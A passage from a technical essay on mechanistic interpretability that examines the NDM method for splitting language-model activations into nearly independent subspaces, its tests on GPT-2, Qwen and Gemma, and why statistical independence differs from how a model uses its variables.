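|---|---|---|
| One disc in each plane | 0 bits | 0.098 |
| One coordinate of each disc in each plane | 0.42 bits | 0.062 |

The second division cuts through both discs but has a lower loss, as happens whenever one radius is more than about 2.4 times the other. Restoring the logarithm and the factor d would give the correct division the lower value at any ratio. Blocks in a language model can differ this much in scale. At layer 9 of GPT-2, NDM produced two 32-dimensional blocks with total variances of about 300 and 4,800, a fourfold difference in standard deviation. Huang and Hahn report that adding the logarithm did not help in preliminary experiments, so the effect may be small in practice, but they give no figures.

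The factor d matters only after merging, when blocks differ in size. If all distances in a block shrink by 1%, the entropy of a 32-dimensional block falls by 0.32 nats and that of a 128-dimensional block by 1.28 nats, four times as much. The same shrinkage changes NDM's loss in proportion to the distance. If every coordinate has a similar variance, distances grow roughly with the square root of the dimension, so the larger block counts only about twice as much. The researchers did weight each block by its dimension when they tried cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance. Without the weights, training had concentrated on the small blocks and neglected the large ones.

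The estimate also assumes a nearly constant density between a point and its nearest neighbour, which is a problem in high dimensions. In an isotropic Gaussian with 32 dimensions, the nearest of 410,000 points is slightly more than half as far away as a typical point. With 128 dimensions, it is about three-quarters as far. Such distances reflect the overall spread of the points more than the local density. The problem is less severe if the points in a block stay close to a lower-dimensional surface.

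The entropy argument therefore makes it plausible, but not certain, that NDM reduces dependence. More direct evidence comes from KSG estimates, which were much lower between NDM's blocks than between blocks of the same sizes along GPT-2's original axes. KSG can miss dependence in high dimensions, so the lower values do not prove that the blocks are close to independent.

### What the merging threshold allows

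Dividing the mutual information by the blocks' dimensions is meant to show what share of their information two blocks have in common. For discrete variables, mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so dividing by entropy would give this share. Huang and Hahn use dimension as a "very rough estimate" of entropy.

The approximation is poor when a large block encodes something simple. Suppose two blocks encode the same yes-or-no property, with both answers equally likely, and share nothing else. Their mutual information is 1 bit, or 0.693 nats. If the blocks are two-dimensional, the normalised value is 0.693/4 = 0.17, which is above the threshold of 0.04. If they are 32-dimensional, it is 0.693/64 = 0.011, so NDM would keep them separate even though they encode the same property.

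KSG gives its results in nats, so a threshold of 0.04 allows two 32-dimensional blocks to share up to 2.56 nats, or 3.7 bits. Two 128-dimensional blocks can share up to 14.8 bits. That is almost enough to identify one token in GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, which would take 15.6 bits if all tokens were equally likely. Blocks can therefore count as "nearly independent" if they share little information per dimension, even when the total is large.

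The rule also compares only two blocks at a time. If one block encoded the exclusive-or of properties stored in two others, every pair could be independent, and NDM would have no basis for merging any of them.

### Toy networks with known groups

Huang and Hahn first tested NDM on small networks in which they had specified groups of mutually exclusive features. One was the 40-feature network described earlier. NDM received only the network's 12-dimensional activations and started with six blocks of two dimensions. After 60,000 steps, each block depended on a single group. Merging the blocks then produced two six-dimensional blocks, one for each group. Each group needs only five dimensions, so each block probably contains one that the network does not use.

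Another network stored groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features in 12 dimensions. Before merging, there were two pairs in which both blocks belonged to the same group. Their normalised mutual information was 0.55 and 0.49, while every other pair was below 0.03. This gap is so wide that the exact threshold hardly matters. The value of 0.55 corresponds to 2.2 nats, or 3.2 bits, between two-dimensional blocks. NDM recovered the correct number and sizes of blocks.

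Two larger networks gave imperfect results. One stored 160 features from two groups in 32 dimensions, and the other stored 400 features from four groups in 64 dimensions. The final divisions were close to the true ones, but some blocks mixed features from more than one group. The researchers attribute most of the errors to the rotation getting stuck in a local minimum rather than to the mutual information estimates.

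They had already added a remedy for this. During the first stage, they regularly took the block with the largest loss and used a random rotation to mix it with another high-loss block that shared information with it. This helped R escape from poor solutions, but it became less effective as the networks grew and did not help in preliminary runs on language models.

In the toy networks, NDM worked best when it looked for each point's nearest neighbour among only three other points, and Huang and Hahn do not know why. This does not fit the entropy argument, because the nearest of three random points gives very little information about local density. The simpler explanation, that a correct division concentrates the points on a few lines, may be closer to why the method works here.

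The researchers applied NDM only to toy networks whose groups occupied clearly perpendicular subspaces. These tests show how well NDM finds such groups when they exist, but not what it returns when they do not. In the extreme case of an isotropic Gaussian, NDM with accurate estimates would stop at the first check and return all 24 of its initial blocks, although any other 24 blocks would be equally independent.

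### Five circuit tests in GPT-2 Small

Nobody has a list of the true variables in a language model, so Huang and Hahn used two tasks for which earlier researchers had worked out the circuit, meaning the components involved and the information they pass on. In one task, GPT-2 completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a two-digit number greater than 32.

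For each test, they ran the model on 1,000 original inputs and on altered versions, such as one with the positions of the two names swapped. They then used activation patching, replacing one block of the original activation with its value from the altered input. If a single block holds the relevant variable, patching that block should change the answer and patching the others should not. They patched at layers where the model had finished collecting the information but had not yet used it:

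- the previous token, at layer 4
- the position of the repeated name, at layer 6
- the same position, at layer 8
- the repeated name itself, at layer 8
- the last two digits of the starting year, at layer 9.

To measure how concentrated the effects were, the researchers used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every block has the same effect, and (S − 1)/S if only one of S blocks has an effect. They regard values above 0.6 as satisfactory. The coefficient was 0.89 in the previous-token test, close to the maximum of 0.91 for 11 blocks. In the year test, patching one 64-dimensional block lowered the probability of a valid answer by 29.7 percentage points, while no other block lowered it by more than 5.4.

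A division could score well on this measure just by putting almost everything in one large block. The researchers therefore also calculated the coefficient after dividing each effect by the block's dimension, and again after dividing it by the block's variance. The table gives the averages over the five tests.

| Division | Effect itself | Per dimension | Per unit of variance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
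| NDM | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Clustered sparse autoencoder features | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Principal components, better of two orders | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Original axes | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

NDM and the clustered features have nearly equal unadjusted effects, and the clusters do better in both tests at layer 8. NDM's lead comes from the two adjusted measures. Its blocks hold the tested variables in fewer dimensions, which makes them more useful to an interpreter, but a single block does not capture a variable much more completely than a single cluster does.

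The clustered features are also an imperfect stand-in for sparse autoencoders. Engels and colleagues' clustering method lets clusters overlap, but Huang and Hahn adapted it to divide the whole space into perpendicular blocks. They built a block for each cluster in turn, using only the directions that earlier clusters had not taken.

The researchers tried 24 combinations of settings for NDM on these same five tests, and 0.71 is the best score. The lowest was 0.52 and the median was 0.63, so a researcher who cannot tune the settings on a known circuit should expect a lower score than 0.71. The choice of settings does not explain NDM's overall lead, because 22 of the 24 combinations scored above 0.56, which was itself the best score for clustered features across 13 settings.

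The score also depended on the texts. The best setting scored 0.71 with activations from MiniPile, a small and varied collection of texts. The same setting scored 0.61 with activations from OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's training data more closely. Huang and Hahn suspect that MiniPile's greater variety helps. Two variables that usually change together in one collection may be easier to separate in another.

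### What the blocks encode

To interpret a block, Huang and Hahn took one activation vector and searched about 1.2 million others for those that pointed in nearly the same direction within the block. They then read the corresponding texts to see what the texts had in common. One block at layer 4 matched an occurrence of the word "a" with other occurrences of "a". Another matched the same occurrence with tokens that followed "under", a third with tokens at about position 118, and a fourth with passages about licences and permissions.

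They found the following in the 11 blocks at layer 4:

| Apparent content | Dimensions of the blocks |
|---|---|
| The current token and its immediate context | 128, 128, 96, 96, 64 |
| Whether the current token has occurred before | 64 |
| The previous token | 64 |
| Position in the text | 32 |
| Topic | 32 |
| Unclear | 32, 32 |

The previous-token block had the largest effect in the corresponding patching test. Patching it changed the difference between the model's scores for the two names by 3.60, compared with 0.03 for the next block. This result is consistent with the role inferred for the block from reading the texts.

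The five blocks for local context take up 512 of the 768 dimensions, and their content overlaps. In one example, one 128-dimensional block encoded that the current token was a first name, and the other encoded that it was "John". The second fact implies the first, so these two blocks cannot be independent. Their mutual information could be several bits and still be far below the merging threshold for blocks of this size.

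The meaning of a block can also change with the input. The repetition block groups different tokens together if they are fairly rare and have already appeared in the text. Otherwise it groups activations by the current token. Huang and Hahn suggest that the model may use the same space for a default value when there is no repetition to record, or that NDM has failed to separate two variables.

Four of the 13 blocks at layer 9 remained unclear, but an unclear block may still matter to the model. In one unclear block at layer 4, almost all vectors have the same direction and differ mainly in length, so comparing their directions reveals little. A block with the same pattern at layer 8 had the largest effect when the researchers changed the position of the repeated name.

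All these descriptions come from the researchers' own reading of examples. In a stricter test, other people or a language model would use a description to predict which new texts a block will group together.

The starting size of 32 dimensions also limits what the blocks can isolate. NDM merges blocks but never splits them, so a variable with only a few possible values has to share its block with other information. Huang and Hahn give sentiment as a likely example. A two-dimensional circle, such as the one for the days of the week, could not have its own block either.

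### Conflicting facts in Qwen and Gemma

Huang and Hahn also applied NDM to Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B, two larger models for which no detailed circuits were available. They wrote prompts that contradict a fact the model learned in training. In one prompt, the model reads "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature" and later has to complete "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". It can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics". The researchers used 552 prizewinners for Qwen and 719 for Gemma, after checking that each model could recall the correct fields.

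The researchers altered the prompts in two ways. In the first, they replaced both occurrences of the name with an invented one, which removes the model's knowledge of the person but keeps the statement in the prompt. In the second, they replaced only the first occurrence, so the knowledge remains but the statement no longer applies to the person in the final sentence. They then patched one block at a time, at every token position.

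Without patching, Qwen copied the answer from the prompt about 60% of the time. Patching a 256-dimensional block at layer 11 with values from the first kind of altered prompt raised this to 100%. Values from the second kind did not change how often Qwen gave its memorized answer. A 64-dimensional block showed the opposite pattern, affecting only the use of the statement in the prompt. Some blocks in Gemma also had a strong effect under one alteration and almost none under the other. When blocks were defined by random rotations, principal components or the original axes, those that mattered under one alteration usually mattered under both.

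This is good evidence that NDM separates parts of the activation that contribute to different answers. But Huang and Hahn caution that a block may hold the person's name, which the model needs to look up the fact, or a signal that the name has occurred before, rather than the fact itself. They tried several thresholds and merging intervals for each model and kept the best, so the examples show what NDM can find after tuning. The chosen threshold was 0.02 for Qwen and 0.01 for Gemma, compared with 0.04 for GPT-2, which suggests that no single threshold suits every model.

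Judging from the texts associated with each block, Qwen's 256-dimensional block seems to hold only "first name" until the tokens identify a particular person, and then that person's field, such as economics. A second block seems to hold the field of the person mentioned most recently, even at later tokens such as "Prize". The researchers propose that the model retrieves the fact in one block and then copies it into another block at later tokens. They have not tested this sequence directly.

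In Qwen, simply cutting the residual stream vector into groups of neighbouring coordinates gave many blocks with little mutual information between them. This was unexpected, because the axes of the residual stream are supposed to be arbitrary. For such a model, the original axes are a more demanding baseline for independence than a random rotation.

### Why merge instead of split

Huang and Hahn also tried the opposite approach, repeatedly splitting the space. To divide it into two parts, they trained a separate rotation for each of three possible pairs of sizes and kept the one with the lowest normalised mutual information. They then divided each part in the same way until no further split had a value below the threshold. This produces a tree, so an interpreter could start with a few large subspaces and examine smaller ones as needed.

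Splitting requires training several rotations and discarding all but one, so it takes longer than merging. In a preliminary test on the starting year at layer 9, it also separated the information less sharply. With splitting, the Gini coefficient was 0.78 for the effects themselves but only 0.55 per dimension and 0.47 per unit of variance, compared with 0.72, 0.67 and 0.78 with merging. Most of the effect with splitting came from a single block of 162 dimensions, more than twice the size of the corresponding block with merging. But the splitting run searched fewer neighbours and trained for only 40,000 steps, so the comparison does not show which approach would be better with equal search and training.

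Huang and Hahn also replaced neighbour distances with the neural estimator MINE, training the rotation to lower the estimate and MINE's network to raise it. KSG estimates showed no significant fall in mutual information. A variant in which networks were trained to reconstruct each block from the other worked better, but left much more mutual information than splitting did. When a rotation is trained against a network, it can succeed by exploiting the network's current weaknesses without making the blocks independent. Huang and Hahn say training difficulties may explain the poor results, and they do not rule out either approach.

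NDM was practical to run on models of this size. One layer of GPT-2 Small took about two hours on a single H100 graphics processor, and one layer of Qwen or Gemma took about eight.

### Related work in 2026

Almost all the evidence about NDM still comes from Huang and Hahn. *Are In-Context Images Worth 10 Dimensions?* (2026) mentions NDM as a way to learn subspaces without supervision, but it studies a subspace whose location stays fixed while the arrangement of points inside it depends on the context. NDM could in principle locate such a subspace, though a description of its contents from one set of texts might not apply to another.

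*From Directions to Regions* (2026), which cites NDM, instead uses a mixture of factor analyzers to model activation space as many Gaussian regions, each with its own centre and directions of variation. The model describes an activation by the centre of its region and its displacement from that centre. NDM applies one rotation to every input, which makes blocks easy to compare across texts. The regional model can use different directions in different parts of the space, so it can represent curved structures that no single rotation would separate.

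Shai and colleagues call for new tools to find independent subspaces in trained transformers without supervision. The small transformers in their study would be a useful test of NDM, because the researchers know which hidden processes generated the training data and can locate the subspace for each one. They could apply NDM without specifying the number of processes or the sizes of the subspaces, then compare its blocks with the known subspaces. Training the same transformers on a process with no independent factors, then applying NDM, would show how often it divides a representation that has no independent parts.

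## Independent in the data, or used separately by the model

Huang and Hahn looked for nearly independent blocks of dimensions, hoping that each block would hold one of the model's variables. Patching single blocks in GPT-2 gave some support for this. Low mutual information would not have supported it on its own, because it describes how activation vectors vary over a set of inputs, not how later layers use them.

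### The inference and its premises

To get from "these parts share little information" to "the model treats them as separate variables", a researcher needs four premises:

1. The estimate is close to the true mutual information.
2. The sampled inputs resemble the other text that the model processes.
3. The parts lie along the directions that later layers read.
4. Later layers use each part in the same way whatever the value of the other.

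Estimators can miss dependence when the parts have many dimensions, and the mutual information between the same two parts can change with the collection of texts. Even if a researcher knew that it was exactly zero across all the texts the model would ever process, the premises about later layers could still be false.

The premise about directions fails, for example, for an isotropic Gaussian. Its parts are independent under every rotation, but the next layer may read only a few particular directions.

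A more basic problem with the premise about separate use is that mutual information depends only on p(a, b). Suppose two networks are identical up to layer 6 and differ afterwards. On the same inputs they have the same activations at layer 6, so every statistic of those activations is the same, including mutual information, the separability index and total correlation. Yet one network may use a and b for unrelated purposes, while the other uses only a combination of them.

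### Independent parts that a later layer combines

Let a and b be independent fair bits, stored as 0 or 1 along two perpendicular directions. A later layer can compute their exclusive-or with two neurons:

output = ReLU(a + b) − 2 ReLU(a + b − 1),

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The output is 1 if exactly one bit is 1. If both are 1, it is 2 − 2 = 0.

Both neurons read only the sum a + b, which lies at 45 degrees to the a and b axes. An interpreter might still list a and b as separate variables, because the mutual information between them is 0 bits. The coordinates along a + b and a − b share 1 bit, like the two coins after rotation, so choosing the rotation with the least mutual information is a poor way to find the direction that this layer reads.

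Neither bit has a consistent effect of its own. Changing a from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1 if b is 0 and lowers it by 1 if b is 1. Writing f(a, b) for the output, we can measure this interaction as

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0) = −2.

The result would be 0 if the output were the sum of one contribution from a and another from b.

Language models also combine independent inputs. Engels and colleagues gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering all 49 combinations of seven starting days and durations of one to seven days. Across these prompts, the starting day and the duration are exactly independent, but the answer depends on both. Patching experiments indicated that the models first copy the day and the duration to the last token. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a transformer that process each token separately, then combine the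 two at around layers 20 to 25.

The starting day, the duration and the answer form a seven-valued version of the exclusive-or. Each has an entropy of log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits over the 49 prompts. Any two are independent and together determine the third, so the total correlation is also 2.81 bits. A researcher who measured only the dependence between day and duration would find none, even though the model goes on to add them.

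### Features of the activations and features of the model

Apollo Research's 2025 post *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* raises a general objection to methods that study the activations of one layer in isolation. It distinguishes features of the activations, which make a layer's statistical structure easy to describe, from features of the model, which the network uses in its computations. It suggests that one could find the activation features by looking for the description of the activations that takes the fewest bits, and the model's features by looking for the decomposition that gives the simplest causal graph across the whole network.

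Methods based on mutual information measure whether parts are independent in the activations, rather than whether the model uses them separately. Total correlation is the number of bits saved by describing several parts together instead of separately, so dividing a space into nearly independent parts means searching for a short description of the data.

Apollo Research gives the example of a network with two inputs, x and y, whose training points all lie on a complicated curve. The network does not use this relationship between x and y. Its activations are functions of the inputs, so the curve would still appear in them, and the mutual information between the parts that hold x and y could be infinite. Real training data contain far more regularities than a network of limited size can learn to use, so some of the dependence in its activations may come from the data alone.

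In another example, a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four directions will learn one for each combination, because each object then activates one direction instead of two. Mutual information would work better here, because if colour and shape are independent and lie in perpendicular subspaces, the separability index is 0 and the best rotation can recover the two subspaces.

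A commenter on the post similarly argued that one should be able to notice such a product without looking at later layers. One of the authors agreed, but replied that noticing the product does not show whether the model uses it. If later layers had a special rule for red squares, the combination would better describe what the model computes, even though the activations would be the same.

In the third example, a layer of ten neurons together approximates x². The next layer uses only one direction, the weighted sum of the neurons that gives the approximation. The other nine dimensions are by-products of the calculation. All ten neurons are functions of x, so they are strongly dependent, but this dependence does not identify which direction matters. The gradient of the output with respect to the ten activations does identify it, because it points along the weighted sum. Commenters suggested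 using such gradients together with activations.

Several commenters accepted the examples but thought the title was too strong. One argued that a layer's activations are a good place to start because they contain everything needed for the model's prediction. Others said that intervening on a feature would show whether the model uses it. The authors replied that such a test can show that a feature has an effect, but is less able to distinguish the model's own feature from a direction that merely resembles it. They said the title contains "may" because they did not claim to have a conclusive argument.

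The objection is correct about what activation statistics can prove, but less informative about how often those statistics mislead in practice, because training could make the parts of a representation match the parts of the process that produced the data.

### Why separate beliefs save dimensions

The experiments of Shai and colleagues give one reason to expect such a match. To predict a sequence that hidden processes generate, a model needs a belief, meaning a probability distribution over the hidden states given the tokens so far. Suppose there are two processes with two states each. If the model assigns probability p to state 1 of the first process and q to state 1 of the second, and the states are independent given the tokens so far, its joint belief is

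(pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q, (1 − p)(1 − q)).

These four probabilities sum to 1, so a general joint belief varies in three dimensions. A belief of this product form depends only on p and q, so the model can store it in two dimensions. For N processes with d₁, …, d_N dimensions, the general belief needs d₁ × … × d_N − 1 dimensions, while the separate beliefs need (d₁ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1). These formulas give the earlier figures of 242 and 10 for the five processes in the experiments.

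The saving is useful only if the belief keeps its product form as the model processes more tokens. Each new token updates the belief by a matrix, followed by rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the matrix for every token is a product of one matrix per process, then

(T₁ ⊗ T₂)(η₁ ⊗ η₂) = (T₁η₁) ⊗ (T₂η₂),

where ⊗ forms all products of entries, T₁ and T₂ are the matrices for the two processes, and η₁ and η₂ are the separate beliefs. A product therefore stays a product, and the model can update each belief by itself. Shai and colleagues call processes that meet this condition conditionally independent.

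Their training data came from three processes with three hidden states each and two generalized processes, whose three-dimensional states are not ordinary probabilities. Each of the first three processes emitted one of three symbols, and each of the other two emitted one of four, so there were 3³ × 4² = 432 possible combinations, each with its own token. The transformers in the main experiments had four layers and 120-dimensional activation vectors. The similar result in the 480-dimensional network matters because 120 dimensions are too few to represent the full joint belief.

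Linear regression on the activations recovered all five beliefs accurately. This does not establish that the network represents them separately, since a joint representation would also contain them. The researchers therefore varied the symbols of one process at a time, holding the other four fixed, and found the subspace in which the activations changed. After training, the dimensions of the five subspaces added up to 14, while the combined data needed 12. The two numbers would be equal if the subspaces were exactly perpendicular, so the separation was nearly complete.

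The division was already present in the token embeddings, before the first layer. The embeddings occupied about 12 dimensions, as expected if the network records the symbol from each process separately. The three processes with three symbols need two dimensions each, and the two with four symbols need three each, for a total of 12.

The researchers then made the product form inaccurate by replacing a proportion ε of tokens with random ones. An observer cannot tell which tokens are random, so the correct belief becomes an average of several products, which is generally not a product. For every value of ε, the networks first compressed their activations to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They expanded into more dimensions only later, but stayed close to 10 when ε was small.

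Transformers therefore seem biased towards separate beliefs, even when this reduces accuracy. This supports using independence as a clue to a network's variables. It also means a network can represent processes more separately than the best possible predictor would, so nearly independent subspaces may reflect the network's approximation as well as the structure of the data.

### Separate beliefs that depend on each other across contexts

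A belief that is a product in each context can still produce dependent activations over many contexts. Take the two processes with beliefs p and q, and suppose that a model meets four kinds of context:

| Share of contexts | p | q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Within any one context, the hidden states of the two processes are independent. Across contexts, a high p usually comes with a high q, and their mutual information is 0.278 bits. If the model stores p and q along perpendicular directions, no rotation gives a lower value, so the separability index is also 0.278 bits. The model could still update and use p and q in separate steps.

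Shai and colleagues tested a case of this kind by arranging the five processes in a chain, so that each process's behaviour depended on the outputs of the earlier ones. The beliefs about the processes then varied together across contexts, but within each context the joint belief was still the product of the separate beliefs. The transformers again learned separate representations.

Interacting agents are a harder case because the influence runs in both directions. In *Beliefs in Feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to predict the joint behaviour of simulated agents, each with a hidden state. In the simplest arrangement, each agent's actions are the other's inputs.

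A conversation has the same structure. Suppose that two speakers influence each other's moods only through what they say. If their moods were independent at the start, someone with a complete transcript learns nothing more about one speaker's mood by learning the other's. Over many conversations, though, the moods may be strongly correlated, because angry remarks provoke angry replies. Similarly, Ehrlich and colleagues prove that if an observer's belief about both of their agents starts as a product, it remains one as long as the observer sees all the agents' actions.

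They also prove that any process that produces two parallel sequences can be described as two agents in a feedback loop. Being able to describe a process this way is therefore no evidence that there are really two agents. The description saves dimensions only if both agents are simple enough.

In the simulations, a linear readout recovered the separate beliefs from the transformers with an R² of at least 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers then replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence. This moved the network's prediction about 98% of the way from its original value to the correct prediction for the altered belief. Mixing the old and new beliefs gave intermediate predictions. This kind of patching did not work well on some other simulated processes.

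With more agents, the difference in dimensions becomes very large. In one simulation, where agents passed messages along as in the game of telephone, separate beliefs for five agents need at most 40 dimensions, while a general joint belief needs 59,048. In practice, the joint beliefs do not fill their space evenly, and 124 principal components capture 95% of their variance. For three to five agents, the number of components needed for the networks' activations was within one of the number needed for separate beliefs, while the joint beliefs needed 2.5 to 11 times as many.

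Hiding one agent's actions from the network can destroy the product form. Suppose a hidden action was equally likely to be one that gives p = q = 0.9 or one that gives p = q = 0.1. The observer has to average the two products. Under the averaged belief, the two hidden states are the same with probability 0.82, and they share 0.32 bits even within this one context. In the researchers' experiment, the correct belief took 8 dimensions when all actions were visible and about 22 when one agent's were hidden. The networks' activations needed an average of 16 and 27 components, respectively, to explain 95% of the variance. The increase appeared in all ten comparisons, although the numbers varied widely between simulations.

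In these cases, a method such as NDM may merge too much. If two agents' beliefs vary together strongly enough across contexts, the estimated mutual information will exceed the threshold, and the method will put both beliefs in one block even though the network can change one without the other. Träuble and colleagues' networks had a related problem with correlated object sizes and viewing angles.

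### Defining reducibility by intervention

Engels and colleagues considered an alternative definition of reducibility based on how the model uses a feature. It starts from a set of prompts and a function that extracts an answer from the model's output, such as the highest-scoring day of the week. A subspace is a representation space if replacing the part of one prompt's activation that lies in it with the same part of a second prompt's activation always changes the extracted answer to the second prompt's. It is minimal if no other representation space has fewer dimensions.

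The definition then asks whether the subspace splits into two perpendicular representation spaces, with projections P₁ and P₂, such that

h(M(P₁x) + M(P₂x)) = h(M(P₁x + P₂x)).

Here M is the rest of the model. The condition means that running M on each part alone and adding the outputs gives the same result as running M on both parts together.

The exclusive-or fails this condition. Suppose the two parts contribute scores g₁(a) and g₂(b), and the answer is 1 if their sum is positive. Then g₁(0) + g₂(1) and g₁(1) + g₂(0) must both be positive, while g₁(0) + g₂(0) and g₁(1) + g₂(1) must not be. But the first two sums have the same total as the last two, so this is impossible.

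Five independent processes could satisfy the condition. A token's probability is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols, so its log probability is a sum of five terms, each depending on one belief. The condition therefore distinguishes two cases that mutual information can't, because the parts are independent in both.

Taken literally, however, the definition is too strict, because it requires each part to be a representation space by itself. Patching either part alone would then have to change the whole answer, which is impossible if the answer depends on two variables. A minimal space could also never be reducible, because either part would be a smaller representation space. A more useful version would drop this requirement and keep the condition on adding outputs.

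Engels and colleagues set the definition aside because it needs a particular set of prompts. Someone searching thousands of autoencoder clusters does not know in advance which task each cluster might serve. The separability index suits the search because it needs no task. Interventions can follow once the search finds a candidate.

### Patching the weekday and month circles

The circles for weekdays and months went through both stages. Engels and colleagues tested them with the weekday prompts and with 144 similar prompts such as "Four months from January is". They counted an answer as correct if the right day or month scored higher than all the others.

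| Model | Correct weekdays, out of 49 | Correct months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

GPT-2 has both circles, yet it did no better than guessing. A model can therefore contain a clear geometric feature that it cannot use for the obvious task. The feature might serve some other purpose, such as predicting which words tend to follow "Monday".

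For the two larger models, the researchers intervened on the token for the starting day or month:

1. Find the five principal components of the activations at one layer, over all the prompts.
2. Fit a linear map from these components to a circle on which the days or months are evenly spaced.
3. Move the activation to the point on the circle for a different day or month.
4. Set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over the prompts.

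They replaced each starting day with each of the other six, and each month with each of the other eleven, for 294 and 1,584 interventions per layer. In the early layers, this changed the models' answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation vector with the one for the new day or month. It usually worked better than replacing all five principal components and leaving the rest unchanged. The effect disappeared after about layers 15 to 17, where the models have copied the information to the last token.

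Averaging the rest of the vector prevents other copies of the original day from interfering with the result. But with those copies averaged out, the experiment shows only that the plane contains enough information to determine the starting day. The model may normally use the other copies as well.

The researchers also tested positions in Mistral 7B at 100 angles and at distances of up to twice the radius from the circle's center. The highest-scoring answer depended mainly on the angle. The angle depends on both coordinates, so the model does not treat the horizontal and vertical positions as separate variables. For this feature, this result is consistent with the high separability index.

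The researchers also tested the intervention on a plane from the automatic search, which had clustered autoencoder directions at layer 8 of Mistral 7B. They fitted a circle in this plane, without using the calendar prompts to choose the plane. They measured the average score of the original answer minus that of the new one, so a more negative number means a stronger effect. At layer 8, the plane from the search gave −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a plane fitted to the prompts. When the researchers applied both planes at layer 6, the one fitted to the prompts at layer 8 had almost no effect (0.029), but the one from the search gave −2.32, so the model uses the plane from the search at more than one layer.

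This is good evidence that statistics can help find features that a model uses. But it covers only one feature, which the researchers had already recognised by eye, so it does not show how many of the other high-scoring clusters would pass the same test.

### Representational independence

Interventions can also test whether two directions affect each other inside the model. In a 2025 study of how language models refuse harmful requests, Wollschläger and colleagues proposed a criterion called representational independence. Roughly, two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged throughout the layers. Perpendicular directions may not meet it, because a later layer can turn a change along one direction into a change along the other.

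This property differs from statistical independence and from having effects that add up. The table compares all three in four simple networks. Each network stores bits a and b along perpendicular directions in the residual stream and writes its outputs in other directions.

| What the network does | I(a; b) | Does removing a change b later? | Do the effects on the output add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
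| Independent bits, used for separate outputs | 0 bits | No | Yes |
| Independent bits, combined by exclusive-or | 0 bits | No | No |
| Two copies of one bit, used for separate outputs | 1 bit | No | Yes |
| Independent bits, but a later layer adds a to b's direction, which the output reads | 0 bits | Yes | Yes |

Mutual information is zero in three of the networks, but only the first network uses its parts separately in every sense. The two copies are as dependent as two bits can be, but the network still handles them separately. Representational independence detects the mixing in the last network but not the exclusive-or, because the exclusive-or network leaves a and b in place and computes their combination elsewhere.

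### When patching a subspace misleads

Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) warn in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a subspace can change a model's behaviour as intended even though the model does not normally use that subspace for the variable in question. The patch can do this by activating a pathway that is dormant on ordinary inputs.

Suppose a network turns a number x into the activation vector (x, 0, x) and computes its output as twice the second coordinate plus the third. The output is always x, and it comes entirely from the third coordinate, because the second is always zero and the first is not used in the computation.

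Now we patch the direction halfway between the first two coordinates. The original input is x = 1, with activation (1, 0, 1), and the replacement is x = 5, with activation (5, 0, 5). Changing only the component along this direction gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced x, even though the third coordinate, which normally carries x, has not changed.

The chosen direction combines two coordinates. The first varies with x but has no effect on the output, and the second affects the output but never varies. Patching either one alone leaves the output at 1. Patching the third coordinate alone changes the output to 5, which identifies it as the true pathway. Comparing the patched vector with natural ones would expose the mistake, because the second coordinate of a natural vector is never 2. High mutual information between x and the patched direction would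 not expose it, since the position along that direction determines x.

The risk is greatest when a researcher searches for the direction with the largest effect, since the search can find such combinations. The risk is lower in the circle experiments because the probe uses only the five directions in which the activations vary most, which largely excludes dormant ones, and the clustering method chose its plane without using the answers. Huang and Hahn also learned their blocks from activations alone, and they discuss the warning in an appendix. A block boundary could still, by chance, separate an inactive pathway from a coordinate that the model ignores.

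### Which evidence supports which claim

The main kinds of evidence support different claims:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Low mutual information between two parts | On these inputs, knowing one part hardly helps to predict the other | Whether later layers read these parts, and whether they combine them |
| High mutual information under every rotation | The representation has no independent perpendicular parts on these inputs | Whether the dependence comes from the data, and whether the model handles the parts separately |
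| Patching one part has the expected effect | The part can control this behaviour | Whether the model normally uses it, and whether it interacts with other parts |
| Removing one part leaves another unchanged in later layers | Later layers do not mix the two representations | Whether the output depends on a combination of them |
| The effects of patching two parts add up | The parts contribute separately to this output | Whether they do so for other outputs and inputs |

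To test separate use directly, a researcher can patch two subspaces in all four combinations: neither, only the first, only the second, and both. If the parts contribute separately, patching both changes the output by the sum of the two single changes. For the exclusive-or with both bits starting at 0, patching either bit alone raises the output by 1, but patching both leaves it at 0.

The result depends on how the researcher measures the output. For the five independent processes, the contributions add in log-probabilities and multiply in probabilities, so a test on probabilities would show an interaction even though the network uses the parts separately. The result also depends on the starting inputs, because if two parts are strongly dependent, some of the four combinations may never occur in ordinary text, and the model's response to them may reveal little about how it normally works.
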